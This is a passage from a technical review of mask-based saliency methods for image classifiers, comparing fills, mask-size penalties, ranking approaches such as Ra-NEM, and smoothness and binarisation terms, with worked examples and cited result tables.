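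When Chang and colleagues learned masks with each of the six fills, CA-GAN had the highest localisation error, at 57.0% against 46.7 to 53.1% for the others. But it had by far the best score on the crop-based measure described earlier (−0.02 against 0.43 to 0.84, where lower is better). They did not expect their small masks to match the large boxes that people draw. In a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, their mask marked parts of the net around the fish.

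Phang and colleagues tested three fills with masking networks: blur, CA-GAN and a second generator called DFNet. They compared these with setting hidden pixels to zero.

| Fill | Localisation error, frozen | Average mask, frozen | Localisation error, retrained | Average mask, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 36.1 | 37.8% | 33.2 | 46.4% |
| Blur | 36.2 | 36.5% | 34.2 | 42.8% |
| CA-GAN | 39.4 | 42.4% | 33.6 | 46.7% |
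| DFNet | 39.6 | 32.7% | 38.7 | 32.3% |

None of the alternatives reduced localisation error, and with a frozen classifier both generators increased it by more than 3 points. On the crop-based measure, DFNet improved the frozen classifier's score from 0.04 to −0.03, but CA-GAN worsened it to 0.11. CA-GAN may have done poorly because the public version was trained only on rectangular holes, whereas DFNet was trained on irregular ones, although Chang and colleagues got good results with the same public version of CA-GAN.

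Phang and colleagues suggest that realistic fills help less when the classifier keeps training on masked images, because it learns to handle unnatural holes. This could explain the results with retrained classifiers, but not those with a frozen one. The evidence that generated content improves masks is mixed, so the main reason to use it is that it keeps the classifier's inputs close to its training data.

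### Distractors

Gupta and colleagues fill the hidden region with a random training photograph, choosing a new one at each step of a per-image optimisation. The kept pixels then have to outweigh the photograph's evidence for other classes. This is a harder test than a plain background, for which a classifier's probabilities are often almost even, so a little evidence can decide the top class.

On 1,000 photographs from a ten-class subset of ImageNet, masks learned over distractors scored higher than masks learned over grey. Both were tested by restoring pixels over grey, as in the frog example, but measuring the probability of the class the classifier had predicted. That probability averaged 0.74 for the distractor masks and 0.65 for the grey masks, even though the grey masks had been trained on the same background used in the test. Distractors probably helped because a mask cannot adapt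 to a background that keeps changing.

The advantage also held when Gupta and colleagues checked every label. Their *completeness* score is low if the classifier gives a label less probability on the masked image than on the original, and their *soundness* score is low if it gives a label more. Distractors raised completeness from 0.64 to 0.84 and soundness from 0.76 to 0.84.

SEAMS, the per-image method of Trędowicz and colleagues, needs no other photographs. It makes a distractor by rotating, swirling and recolouring the image itself, and combines this with blur:

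$$\tilde{x} = M\odot x + M''\odot x_{\text{dist}} + (1-M-M'')\odot x_{\text{blur}}, \qquad M''=\min(1-M,\alpha)$$

The number $\alpha$ is the mask's size budget, which the optimiser learns along with the mask. The blur preserves the layout of the scene and reduces artefacts. The distractor is meant to stop the mask from relying on colours and textures that survive blurring.

A fully hidden pixel is a mixture of $\alpha$ parts distractor and $1-\alpha$ parts blur. The mask's budget sets $\alpha$ and starts at 0.25, so the distractor makes up a quarter of each hidden pixel at first. But the budgets for class probabilities end below 0.02, which leaves hidden pixels more than 98% blur. The distractor therefore has little influence late in the optimisation, which may be why the masks did so much worse over grey. Fixing the distractor's share separately from the budget would keep that share from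 shrinking.

### Switching off the hidden region inside the network

Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, hide the region inside the classifier, so they don't have to choose a fill. Their method tracks the mask through a convolutional network, in which each position in a layer combines values from a small window of the layer before. After each convolution, the method calculates what share of each position's window was visible. It keeps the activation if that share is above a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. When nothing is hidden, the modified network gives the same output as the original.

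The method does not remove the hidden pixels completely. At the edge of the mask, a window contains both visible and hidden pixels, and their effects cannot be separated once the convolution has combined them. Chanchal and colleagues call this *leakage*, and it is worst for scattered masks, where many windows cross an edge. They used a threshold of zero, which switches off only positions whose windows are entirely hidden. A higher threshold would reduce leakage but also discard some visible pixels.

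The current version works only for convolutional networks and needs access to their internals. A hard threshold also provides no useful gradient, so training a masking network this way would require an approximation. Chanchal and colleagues instead used the search tool ReX to find small sets of pixels sufficient to keep the original label with at least 90% of the original confidence. The table gives the average size of these sets on a sample of 150 ImageNet photographs.

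| Replacement | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-V2 | RegNetY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.0% | 17.4% | 6.3% |
| Average value | 13.0% | 17.4% | 6.7% |
| Minimum value | 20.3% | 18.3% | 10.2% |
| Maximum value | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9.7% |
| Activation-Deactivation | 23.8% | 26.7% | 15.9% |

Changing only the fill from zero to the maximum value doubles the size of the explanation for ResNet-50, while the size for EfficientNet-V2 varies by only about one percentage point across the four fills. As a result, ResNet-50 needs fewer pixels than EfficientNet-V2 with a fill of zero, but more with the maximum value. A ranking of classifiers by mask size may therefore partly reflect how each one responds to the fill.

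The selected pixels change as well. The sets found with different fills overlapped by 0.56 to 0.78, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical sets, but they overlapped with those from Activation-Deactivation by at most 0.47. In a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat, only the Activation-Deactivation set included any of the animal, although EfficientNet-V2 output "ibex" for every set. Including the animal makes the set more plausible to a person, but does not show that it is more faithful.

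Chanchal and colleagues also pasted each set onto 100 plain backgrounds. The sets from Activation-Deactivation usually kept their label more often, which may be partly because they are larger. When pasted onto 100 photographs of other classes, they kept the label only about 20% of the time, so even these sets are sufficient only against certain backgrounds.

Hiding pixels inside the network does not determine the correct size either. LayerMask, an earlier method that pads the hidden region with neighbouring activations, gave sets of 7.7% for ResNet-50, about a third the size of those from Activation-Deactivation.

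## Controlling the size of the mask

The objective and the fill don't determine the size of the mask. A mask that shows the whole image preserves the class, so researchers add a penalty, a constraint or a budget to make the mask smaller. Which one they choose affects how much of the classifier's evidence the mask shows.

### The average-value penalty

The simplest method adds the average mask value, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the loss. Many papers write this as an L1 norm, $\lVert M\rVert_1$, which for values between 0 and 1 is their sum. On a 224 by 224 image, the sum is 50,176 times the average, so a weight copied from one paper to another can be wrong by that factor.

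Even published weights can mislead. Taken literally, Dabkowski and Gal's ImageNet weights would make the all-ones mask almost impossible to beat, because hiding part of the image would lower the loss by at most 0.001, while the mask's edges would raise it by far more. Their masks are much smaller than the whole image, so their code presumably scales the terms differently.

With $N$ pixels, the penalty has the same derivative, $\lambda/N$, with respect to every mask value, so a pixel stays visible only if hiding it would raise the rest of the loss by more than $\lambda/N$.

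An invented example shows the effect of increasing the area weight $\lambda$. A photograph shows a dog on a leash, and the optimiser can select one of four regions. The loss is $-\ln p + \lambda \times \text{area}$, where $p$ is the probability of "dog" for the masked-in image. The lowest loss at each weight is in bold.

| Region kept | Area | $p$ | $-\ln p$ | Loss, $\lambda=0.01$ | Loss, $\lambda=0.1$ | Loss, $\lambda=1$ | Loss, $\lambda=5$ |
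|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 100% | 0.97 | 0.030 | **0.040** | 0.130 | 1.030 | 5.030 |
| Dog plus leash | 33% | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.055 | **0.084** | 0.381 | 1.701 |
| Head plus leash | 11% | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.106 | 0.116 | **0.215** | 0.655 |
| Head alone | 8% | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.224 | 0.231 | 0.303 | **0.623** |

A smaller region becomes the best one when the weight times the reduction in area exceeds the rise in $-\ln p$. Going from the head plus leash to the head alone raises $-\ln p$ by 0.118 and reduces the area by 0.03 of the image, so the switch happens at a weight of 0.118/0.03, or about 3.9. The same calculation gives about 0.03 for the switch from the whole image to the dog plus leash, and about 0.25 for the switch from the dog plus leash to the head plus leash.

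The last switch removes the leash, which the classifier uses as a shortcut. The leash isn't part of the dog, but it raises the probability from 0.80 to 0.90 while covering only 3% of the image. The classifier may therefore do worse on dogs without leashes. At a weight of 5, the mask shows only the dog's head, so the classifier looks more sensible than it is to someone checking it.

With this loss, the weight roughly sets how large a relative fall in probability the optimiser will accept to shrink the mask by one percentage point of area. At a weight of 1, the limit is about 1% of the probability's current value. At a weight of 3.9, it is about 4%, which is roughly the fall per point from removing the leash. This interpretation becomes less accurate once the loss also contains smoothness and destruction terms.

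### Penalising size only after the mask has worked

An ordinary penalty pushes the mask to shrink even while it is failing at its task. Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction*, train masks to destroy the evidence in an image, and switch the penalty on only once the masked-out image gets a different label from the original:

$$R(M)=\begin{cases}\lambda\lVert M\rVert_1 & \text{if } \arg\max_k f_k\big(X\odot(1-M)\big)\neq \arg\max_k f_k(X)\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

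While the classifier still gives the original label, the mask can grow without penalty. After the label changes, the penalty shrinks the mask until the label returns or the entropy term outweighs the reduction in the penalty. Żołna and colleagues report that this avoids a problem with small objects. They still set $\lambda$ by hand, aiming for masks that keep about 50% of the pixels, so the average mask size reflects their choice and isn't a finding about the classifier.

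Phang and colleagues extend the rule to preservation. Their penalty for the masked-in image applies only if the classifier labels that image correctly, and their penalty for the masked-out image applies only if the classifier mislabels it. They found that tuning the weights of the two penalties separately helped a lot.

These weights are one reason the ImageNet mask sizes are hard to compare. With a frozen classifier, the search gave a masked-out weight of 10 and a masked-in weight of 1 for the objective of preserving the class while maximising entropy, but a value of 15 for both weights when the objective was to preserve and destroy the class. The penalties therefore probably account for some of the threefold gap in mask size between these two objectives.

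The rule does not keep the leash in the mask. All four regions in the example score 0.80 or more for "dog", so the masked-in penalty always applies, just as an ordinary penalty would. The condition matters only near the point where the label changes.

The masked-out penalty of Phang and colleagues also works poorly on photographs that the classifier mislabels. The masked-out image probably has the wrong label too, so the penalty applies from the start and shrinks the mask even though masking did not cause the error. Żołna and colleagues avoid this by comparing the masked-out image's label with the classifier's label for the full image, and by training the masking network only on images that the classifier labels correctly.

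### Fixing the area in advance

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object to weights altogether. The classifier's response, the mask's area and its smoothness have no common unit, so different weights give different masks with no clear way to compare them. They instead fix the area at a fraction $a$ of the image and look for the mask of that area with the highest class score:

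$$m_a = \underset{m:\ \lVert m\rVert_1 = aN}{\arg\max}\ s_c\big(\Phi(X,m)\big)$$

Here $s_c$ is the classifier's raw score for class $c$, before conversion to a probability. The method is a form of per-image optimisation.

Gradient descent cannot enforce an exact area directly, so Fong and colleagues add a penalty based on sorting. They sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with a target list $r_a$, which has $(1-a)N$ zeros followed by $aN$ ones:

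$$R_a(m) = \lVert \text{sort}(m) - r_a\rVert^2$$

For a mask with values 0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 and a target area of 40%, the sorted values are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the target values are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.22. Minimising it pushes the two largest values towards 1 and the others towards 0, wherever those pixels are in the image. The penalty's weight is very large (300, doubling twice during the optimisation), so the penalty acts almost like a hard constraint and the weight's exact value has little effect on the result.

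To choose between areas, the method repeats the optimisation for several values of $a$ and takes the smallest one whose mask reaches a required score. The user sets this score, which is easier to interpret than a weight. Of the four regions in the dog example, a required probability of 0.90 selects the head plus leash, and 0.95 selects the whole dog plus leash.

Fixing the area can also find masks that no penalty weight selects. Suppose the head plus two thirds of the leash covers 10% of the image and gives a probability of 0.85. At every weight, either the head alone or the head with the whole leash has a lower loss, so increasing the weight on the average-value penalty shrinks the mask straight from 11% to 8%. Fixing the area at 10% would return the intermediate mask.

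Each area needs its own optimisation of 1,600 steps, so Fong and colleagues try only six areas: 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the image. If a classifier needed 11% of the image, the method would report 20%. A single fixed area also suits a masking network poorly, because the network has to produce masks for both close-ups and distant objects.

### Minimum and maximum areas

Stalder and colleagues adapt the sorting idea to a masking network by replacing the single target with a range. They sort the values of a class's mask from highest to lowest, giving a list $q$. A second list, $q^{\min}$, starts with ones for the minimum area $a$ and continues with zeros, and a third, $q^{\max}$, does the same for the maximum area $b$. The penalty is

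$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max\big(q^{\min}_i - q_i,\,0\big) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max\big(q_i - q^{\max}_i,\,0\big)$$

Suppose an image has ten pixels and the mask area must be between 20% and 50%. The two largest mask values should then equal 1 and the five smallest should equal 0. If the sorted values are 1, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and four zeros, the second value is 0.3 too low and the sixth is 0.2 too high. Adding these errors and dividing by the ten pixels gives $B = (0.3 + 0.2)/10 = 0.05$.

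Stalder and colleagues say that areas between the two limits should not incur a further penalty. But their full area term also includes the average value of the mask, with the same weight, so the mask still shrinks inside the range. For a photograph with one labelled class and a mask of zeros and ones, the two parts add up to a price that rises in steps:

| Area of the mask | Price of one more pixel |
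|---|---|
| Below the minimum | 0 |
| Between the limits | $\lambda/N$ |
| Above the maximum | $2\lambda/N$ |

Below the minimum, the lower limit exactly cancels the average-value penalty, so enlarging the mask adds no net penalty. This doesn't force the mask to grow, but it lets the network use the area up to the minimum for any evidence that improves the other terms.

A minimum area can keep a small shortcut in the mask. If the minimum in the dog example were 11%, the head alone would incur the same penalty as the head plus leash, so the leash would stay at every weight. With a minimum of 10%, the leash would drop out of the mask at a weight of about 12 instead of 3.9. But choosing a minimum that keeps the shortcut takes luck, since nobody knows in advance how much area the shortcut needs.

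### A learned budget

Trędowicz and colleagues let the optimiser choose the area for each image, through the budget $\alpha$ that also sets the share of distractor in their fill. Each pixel has an unrestricted number $\ell_i$, which they turn into a mask value in two steps:

$$u_i = \ln\big(1+e^{\ell_i}\big),\qquad M_i = \text{clip}\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{u_i}{\text{mean}(u)},\,0,\,1\right)$$

The first step makes every number positive. The second scales the numbers so that they average exactly $\alpha$, then reduces anything above 1 to 1. Suppose four pixels have $u$ values of 6, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the budget $\alpha$ is 0.5. Scaling gives mask values of 1.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, which average 0.5. Clipping then reduces the first value to 1 and the average to 0.375, so the budget is an upper limit on the mask's average value. Raising one pixel's $u$ value lowers every other pixel's share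 of the budget.

The loss adds $2\alpha$ to the earlier squared error, and gradient descent adjusts the budget $\alpha$ together with the mask. Users no longer have to pick an area, but the weight of 2 plays the same role as $\lambda$ did before. For a class probability, the squared error is at most 1, so any budget above 0.5 gives a higher loss than hiding the whole image would.

The same weight can give different masks under different losses. In the dog example, if the budget equals the area, the squared errors relative to the full image are 0.0004 for the dog plus leash, 0.0049 for the head plus leash and 0.0289 for the head alone. The optimiser drops the leash at any weight above 0.8, so at a weight of 2 it keeps only the head. With $-\ln p$ as the loss, it keeps the leash at a weight of 2. Squared error rises only slightly when the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.80, which makes it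 a risky choice for finding small shortcuts.

### Why no single size is right

The right mask size depends on how much redundant evidence the image contains and whether the classifier uses it. Żołna and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every image consists of two identical copies side by side. If a classifier uses only the left copy, its sufficient region and its destroying region both lie in the left half and could be the same size. For a classifier that can use either copy, one copy is sufficient, but a destroying region has to cover both and so needs about twice the area.

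Real photographs vary in the same way. The two regions differ greatly in size in the seal photograph, but much less in a photograph of a porcupine. For the porcupine, Fong and colleagues found that keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher class score than the full image, and that blurring about 20% lowered the score as much as blurring everything. An objective that combines preservation and destruction must use one mask size for both, and no single size suits both in the seal photograph.

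A small mask can also hide a shortcut by showing a different region that is sufficient for the same label. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, describe a photograph of a tennis player that a ResNet-50 labels "tennis racket". Their search tool, MULTEX, found three separate regions that each keep the label. The model's confidence is about 0.23 for each of the two regions that include part of the racket, and 0.25 for the third, which is part of the player's shorts. A method that returns one small mask could easily return a piece of the racket, and the user would not learn that part of the shorts is also enough to produce the label.

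The confidence in all three regions is low, and a stricter standard would rule them out or require larger ones. But the case suggests looking for several small masks instead of one mask of the correct size. MULTEX does this by ranking the pixels once and then extracting several sufficient sets from the ranking, with a limit on overlap that the user chooses. It is not guaranteed to find them all, because the number of minimal sufficient sets can grow exponentially with image size, as Chockler and colleagues show.

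A larger mask doesn't necessarily reveal the shortcut either. In the dog example, the 33% mask contains both the leash and the whole dog, so a viewer could attribute the leash to a careless outline. The shortcut becomes obvious only when one compares mask sizes. Shrinking the mask from 33% to 11% removes the body but keeps the leash, which shows that the leash contributes more per pixel than the body does.

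### Ranking all the pixels

A ranking of pixels from most to least important gives a mask of every size, because its first $k$ pixels form a mask of size $k$. For the dog photograph, ranking the head first, then the leash, the body and the background, reproduces all four regions.

An ordinary small mask is a poor source for such a ranking because it does not usefully rank the pixels it hides. Trędowicz and colleagues encountered this problem when they kept the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest by interpolation. The average class probability was 80% after 50 optimisation steps but only 73% after 500. They attribute the drop to the sparser masks that longer runs produce, which rank fewer pixels.

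Møller and colleagues train their masking network, Ra-NEM, to produce the ranking directly. They start from the insertion curve, which plots the classifier's output as pixels return to the image in order of importance. Let $c(i)$ be the probability of the classifier's original top class when only the first $i$ of $N$ pixels are visible. The area under the curve is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(i)$$

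Computing the area under the curve exactly would take 50,176 runs of the classifier per image. But the area is the average of $c(i)$ over all sizes, so drawing a size $k$ at random and computing $c(k)$ gives the right answer on average. Training on random sizes therefore maximises the area, and the loss needs no size penalty.

Selecting the top $k$ pixels causes two difficulties. A fixed selection never tests the pixels just below the cut-off, and the selection has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in a pixel's score usually leaves the set unchanged. Ra-NEM handles the first with random noise and the second with a substitute gradient. One training step works as follows:

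1. Run the full image through the frozen classifier and record its top class. The masking network outputs a score for every pixel.
2. Divide the range from 1 to 50,176 into six equal bins and draw one value of $k$ from each. Carry out steps 3 to 6 for each of the six values.
3. Normalise the scores so that their exponentials add up to 1, then add a separate random number to each, $g=-\ln(-\ln U)$, where $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1. This is called *Gumbel noise*.
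4. Sort the noisy scores from highest to lowest. Give the first $k$ pixels a mask value of 1 and the rest a value of 0.
5. Fill the hidden pixels with zeros, blur or noise, chosen at random, and run the classifier on the result.
6. Use the negative probability of the recorded class as the loss.
7. Update the masking network by gradient descent. For the gradient only, treat each mask value as a smooth S-shaped function of the difference between the pixel's noisy score and the score at the cut-off.

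The *Gumbel top-k* method, which adds Gumbel noise to the scores and sorts them, is equivalent to drawing pixels one at a time without replacement, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their scores. Suppose three pixels have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $k$ is 2. The sample includes the lowest-scoring pixel about 29% of the time, so the network can learn when it has ranked that pixel too low.

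After training, the network needs neither the noise nor a value of $k$. It outputs scores in one pass, and a user can choose any cutoff in the ranking. The scores give only an order, so a pixel with twice the score of another does not necessarily have twice the effect.

Drawing a single $k$ per image instead of six cut training time for a ResNet-50 from 700 seconds to 252, but lowered the faithfulness score from 0.61 to 0.52.

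Drawing $k$ evenly is also a choice about size, because only about one draw in fifty keeps less than 2% of the image. The order of the first pixels therefore has little effect on the loss, although those pixels matter most to a person looking for a small sufficient region. Drawing small values of $k$ more often would give them more weight, but it would also bring back a setting to choose.

### When one ranking can be best at every size

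Let $T_n$ be the set of $n$ pixels that best preserves the classifier's output. Møller and colleagues call the classifier's behaviour on an image monotonic if each best set contains the one before it:

$$T_n \subset T_{n+1}\quad\text{for every } n$$

Under this assumption, one ranking of the pixels contains the best set of every size, and maximising the area under the insertion curve finds it. The first $n$ pixels of any ranking can score no higher than $T_n$, the best set of size $n$. If the best sets are nested, adding pixels in the order in which they join these sets reaches this limit at every size, and so maximises the area.

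The assumption can easily fail. Suppose a picture consists of three equal patches: a dog's face, the front of its body and the rear. The face alone gives a probability of 0.5, and either half of the body alone gives 0.4. The face with one half gives 0.6, but the two halves together give 0.9. The face is therefore the best single patch, but it isn't in the best pair. Ranking the face first gives 0.5 and then at most 0.6, for a total of 1.1. Ranking the two halves of the body first gives 0.4 and then 0.9, for a total of 1.3, so the optimal ranking puts the face last. Cutting that ranking after one patch would select half of the body instead of the face.

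Fong and colleagues tested the weaker property that the best score rises with the area, for areas smaller than the one that matches the full image's score. It held for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. This does not show that the best sets are nested. In the three-patch example, the best score rises from 0.5 to 0.9 even though the two sets share no patches. If the test used only their six areas, it is also easy to pass, because an image that needs just 10% of its area to match the full image's score has only one smaller area, with nothing to compare it to.

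Møller and colleagues accept that monotonicity is probably unrealistic for many models. They reply that training doesn't depend on it, since the network still learns a ranking that preserves the output well across sizes, and that anyone who draws a single importance map assumes a similar order. That is a fair defence of the method, but if monotonicity doesn't hold, the top 5% of the ranking may not be the best possible 5%.

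A ranking trained this way also does little to reveal redundant evidence, because every image in the training loss keeps the top-ranked pixels. Once the first seal's face has brought the probability close to 1, adding the second face barely changes the loss, so the second face can end up almost anywhere in the ranking. Training a second ranking on images with the top $k$ pixels removed would reward the network for ranking both faces highly.

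## Controlling sharpness through the loss

People call a mask sharp when it has abrupt edges, when its values are close to 0 or 1, or when it follows fine detail in the image. These properties can occur separately. A mask of 0.3 on the left half of an image and 0.7 on the right has an abrupt edge but no values near 0 or 1. A hard-edged disc over a dog has abrupt edges and binary values, but it doesn't trace the legs or ears. Different parts of the loss control each property:

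| Property | What increases it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt edges | Binarisation penalties | Squared total variation |
| Values near 0 or 1 | Binarisation penalties, sorted area targets, thresholding | Squared total variation |
| Fine detail | The classifier terms together with the area penalty | Both forms of total variation |

The resolution of the masking network's output also limits fine detail, whatever the loss.

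### Squared and absolute total variation

Take one row of pixels in which the mask rises from 0 to 1 in $n$ equal steps of $1/n$. The squared form of total variation adds up the squares of the steps, and the absolute form adds up their sizes:

$$\text{squared: } n\cdot\frac{1}{n^2}=\frac{1}{n}\qquad\qquad \text{absolute: } n\cdot\frac{1}{n}=1$$

The squared form rewards blur because a wider edge has a lower penalty. The absolute form gives the same penalty for an edge of any width, even if the steps are unequal, because any rise from 0 to 1 without a dip adds up to 1. Fong and Vedaldi raise the differences to the third power, which gives a penalty of $1/n^2$ for an edge of $n$ equal steps and rewards blur even more.

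| Form | Penalty, one step | Penalty, ten steps | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 1 | 1 | Stalder and colleagues, Suhail and colleagues, *EXP-CAM*, *SSplain*, *What You Read is What You Classify* |
| Squared | 1 | 0.1 | Dabkowski and Gal, Phang and colleagues |
| Cubed | 1 | 0.01 | Fong and Vedaldi |

A hard-edged square of 100 by 100 pixels has a penalty of about 400 in every form. Softening its edges over ten steps cuts the squared penalty to about 40 but leaves the absolute penalty at about 400. An optimiser can therefore avoid most of the squared penalty by blurring the mask, but it has to shorten the outline to reduce the absolute penalty.

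The absolute form measures the outline along the pixel grid. Each row or column that crosses a solid, convex shape adds 2, so a disc 100 pixels across has the same penalty as the square that encloses it. Only the area penalty pushes the optimiser to cut off the corners.

Absolute total variation permits sharp edges but doesn't favour them over gradual ones. The average-value penalty doesn't favour them either, because a ramp centred on an edge has the same average as a jump. Stalder and colleagues get sharp transitions by combining absolute total variation with their sorted area limits, which push the highest mask values towards 1 and the lowest towards 0. They describe the resulting masks as effectively binary.

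The penalty's weight matters as well as its form. Dabkowski and Gal used the squared form, yet they judged their masks for two of three classifiers precise enough to serve as object outlines. They argue that a masking network has difficulty producing adversarial patterns, so it needs less smoothing than per-image optimisation does.

### Why masks still need smoothing

A visible pixel surrounded by hidden ones differs from its four neighbours, so it adds 4 to the penalty in either form. A thousand scattered pixels add about 4,000, while a solid 32 by 32 block adds 128. Without this penalty, masks tend to break up. *EXP-CAM*, which trains a new mask generator for each image and so counts as per-image optimisation, reports that the area penalty alone often produces speckle.

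The two forms differ most on faint adversarial masks. The linear example in the section on fills used a mask of 0.98 on half the pixels and 1 on the rest. If the two values are mixed at random across the image, about 50,000 neighbouring pairs differ by 0.02. These differences add about 1,000 to the absolute penalty but only 20 to the squared one, while the hard-edged square adds 400 to both. The squared form therefore penalises the adversarial pattern much less than the square, and the absolute form penalises it more.

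Gupta and colleagues provide evidence that smoothing improves faithfulness as well as appearance. They optimised masks for 1,600 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and scored the masks for completeness (not understating a label's probability) and soundness (not overstating it) on the classifier's two most probable labels.

| Total variation weight | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
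|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Soundness | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

One ImageNet photograph illustrates low soundness. The classifier gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. With a total variation weight of 0.001, the mask for "desktop computer" raised that label's probability to an average of 0.29 across all numbers of visible pixels. Increasing the weight to 0.01 lowered this average to 0.15, while the average for "desk" fell only from 0.70 to 0.65.

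A useless mask can score well on soundness because it rarely overstates anything. A random map, for example, scored 0.69 on the researchers' ten-class subset of ImageNet. The soundness gained from smoothing is therefore useful only if completeness stays high, and smoothing can lower it. In a second CIFAR-10 test, which scored only masks that kept 20 to 60% of the pixels, the largest smoothing weight raised soundness from 0.10 to 0.19 but lowered completeness from 0.99 to 0.80.

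Gupta and colleagues also prove that, for linear classifiers, requiring a mask to be one unbroken run of features can prevent it from supporting the wrong label. Suppose 1,000 features each add +1 or −1 to a score, with 600 positive and 400 negative, so the correct label is the positive one. An unrestricted mask can keep only the negative features and support the wrong label. If the features are shuffled and the mask must be an unbroken run of 300, it will contain about 180 positive and 120 negative features, and a negative majority is very unlikely. In general, a run length proportional to $\log(d)/\gamma^2$ is enough to rule out the wrong label with high probability, where $d$ is the number of features and $\gamma$ is the classifier's margin.

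The proof requires the pixels to be shuffled, so it doesn't apply to ordinary photographs. In a photograph, evidence for a wrong label can sit in one compact patch, which a smooth mask can easily select.

Random changes to the image can also help prevent adversarial patterns. Fong and Vedaldi use total variation and also shift the image by up to three pixels relative to the mask during optimisation. Trędowicz and colleagues do not use total variation, but rotate, crop, rescale and recolour the masked image before running the classifier, so a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions is unlikely to work.

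Training against changing classifiers may also reduce the need for smoothing. The search by Phang and colleagues selected total variation weights of 0.01 or 0.05 for single objectives with a frozen classifier. With retrained classifiers, it selected 0.001 when the objective was to destroy the class and zero when it was to maximise entropy.

### Thin and scattered evidence

Total variation favours compact regions, even when the classifier relies on a thin structure. A blood vessel 3 pixels wide and 100 long has a penalty of 206, whereas a 17 by 17 block of almost the same area has a penalty of 68. Keeping the vessel in the mask therefore requires a larger improvement in the classifier terms. Under the squared form, the optimiser can cut the penalty by about 90% by fading the mask out over ten steps on each side, but this quadruples the mask's area and leaves the surrounding background partly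 visible.

*SSplain* deals with this kind of image, since doctors judge the severity of retinopathy of prematurity from the width and curvature of retinal vessels. The method uses absolute total variation with a weight of only $10^{-5}$ and fixes the mask at zero outside the vessels, so smoothing cannot spread into the background. Each iteration improves the mask by gradient descent while pulling it towards two corrected copies. One keeps only the largest values, at most half as many as there are vessel pixels, and the other limits every value to between 0 and 1. *SSplain* argues that smoothing a mask with a Gaussian kernel, as the fixed-area method of Fong and colleagues does, breaks up the vessels.

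This works because the input images have already been reduced to white vessels on black, which identifies the relevant pixels. In an ordinary photograph the relevant pixels aren't marked, and marking them would require already knowing what the mask is supposed to find.

Scattered evidence causes a similar problem in sequences. *What You Read is What You Classify* explains a classifier that assigns DNA sequences to groups of organisms. Each sequence has about 250 tokens, and each token represents six letters of DNA. In one dimension, a visible segment of any length adds 2 to the absolute penalty, 1 for each end. The loss weights total variation and the average mask value equally, so extending a segment by one token adds 1 unit. Showing a lone token adds 3, so it needs three times the benefit to be worth including.

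The resulting masks have an average of 3.35 visible segments, with a mean length of 51 tokens. The paper presents them as easier to read than the scattered tokens marked by LIME, which fits a simple model around one input. But transformers can combine tokens from anywhere in a sequence, so LIME's output may be more faithful. The entropy term, which favours covering all the evidence, is probably more responsible for the long segments than the smoothness penalty, because filling a two-token gap leaves the loss unchanged and filling a longer gap increases it unless the classifier terms improve.

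### Pushing values to 0 or 1

Suhail and colleagues and *EXP-CAM* add a penalty on intermediate values:

$$L_{\text{bin}}=\sum_i \big(m_i-m_i^2\big)$$

Each term is zero at 0 and 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at 0.5. Its slope is $1-2m$, so minimizing it pushes values above 0.5 up and values below 0.5 down. The penalty does not depend on the classifier, so it can turn a weak preference of 0.55 into a 1 and make the mask look more certain than the evidence warrants.

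This penalty also resolves the indifference of absolute total variation. An edge of $n$ equal steps adds $(n^2-1)/(6n)$ to the binarisation penalty, which is zero for a single jump and 1.65 for ten steps. Combined with the absolute form, any positive weight on it makes the single jump best. With the squared form, the two penalties pull in opposite directions, and their sum is lowest at

$$n=\sqrt{\frac{6\lambda_{\text{tv}}}{\lambda_{\text{bin}}}-1}$$

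With the squared form of total variation, the best edge is about eight steps wide if the total variation weight is ten times the binarisation weight. In five examples from *EXP-CAM*, the binarisation weight ranges from a fiftieth to about half of the total variation weight. Those weights are enough for sharp edges with the absolute form, but with the squared form they would favour edges roughly 3 to 17 steps wide.

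Both papers also threshold the mask during training, so the classifier receives only fully visible or fully hidden pixels. Because a threshold has no useful gradient, they use a *straight-through estimator*, which applies the threshold when computing the masked image but ignores it when computing the gradient. If the threshold is 0.5 and a pixel has a mask value of 0.4, the pixel is hidden from the classifier. The gradient can still raise the value over several steps until it passes 0.5 and the pixel appears. This gradient describes the effect of a small change to the pixel, so it may poorly predict the effect of revealing the pixel fully.

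*Gumbel-Softmax* sampling makes the choice random. The masking network outputs a number $\ell$ for each pixel, and training adds noise $g$, the difference between two draws of Gumbel noise:

$$M=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell+g)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the mask values are to 0 or 1. If $\ell+g$ is 0.2, the mask value is 0.60 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.98 at 0.05. Low temperatures give almost binary masks but leave most pixels with almost no gradient.

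Phang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.01 to 0.5, with and without straight-through rounding, and report no major improvement in localisation. They print results for binary masks only with CA-GAN as the fill, where the masks raised the localisation error from 39.4 to 42.9% for a frozen classifier and from 33.6 to 38.1% for retrained ones. These are single runs with one fill, so they don't show that binary masks are worse in general.

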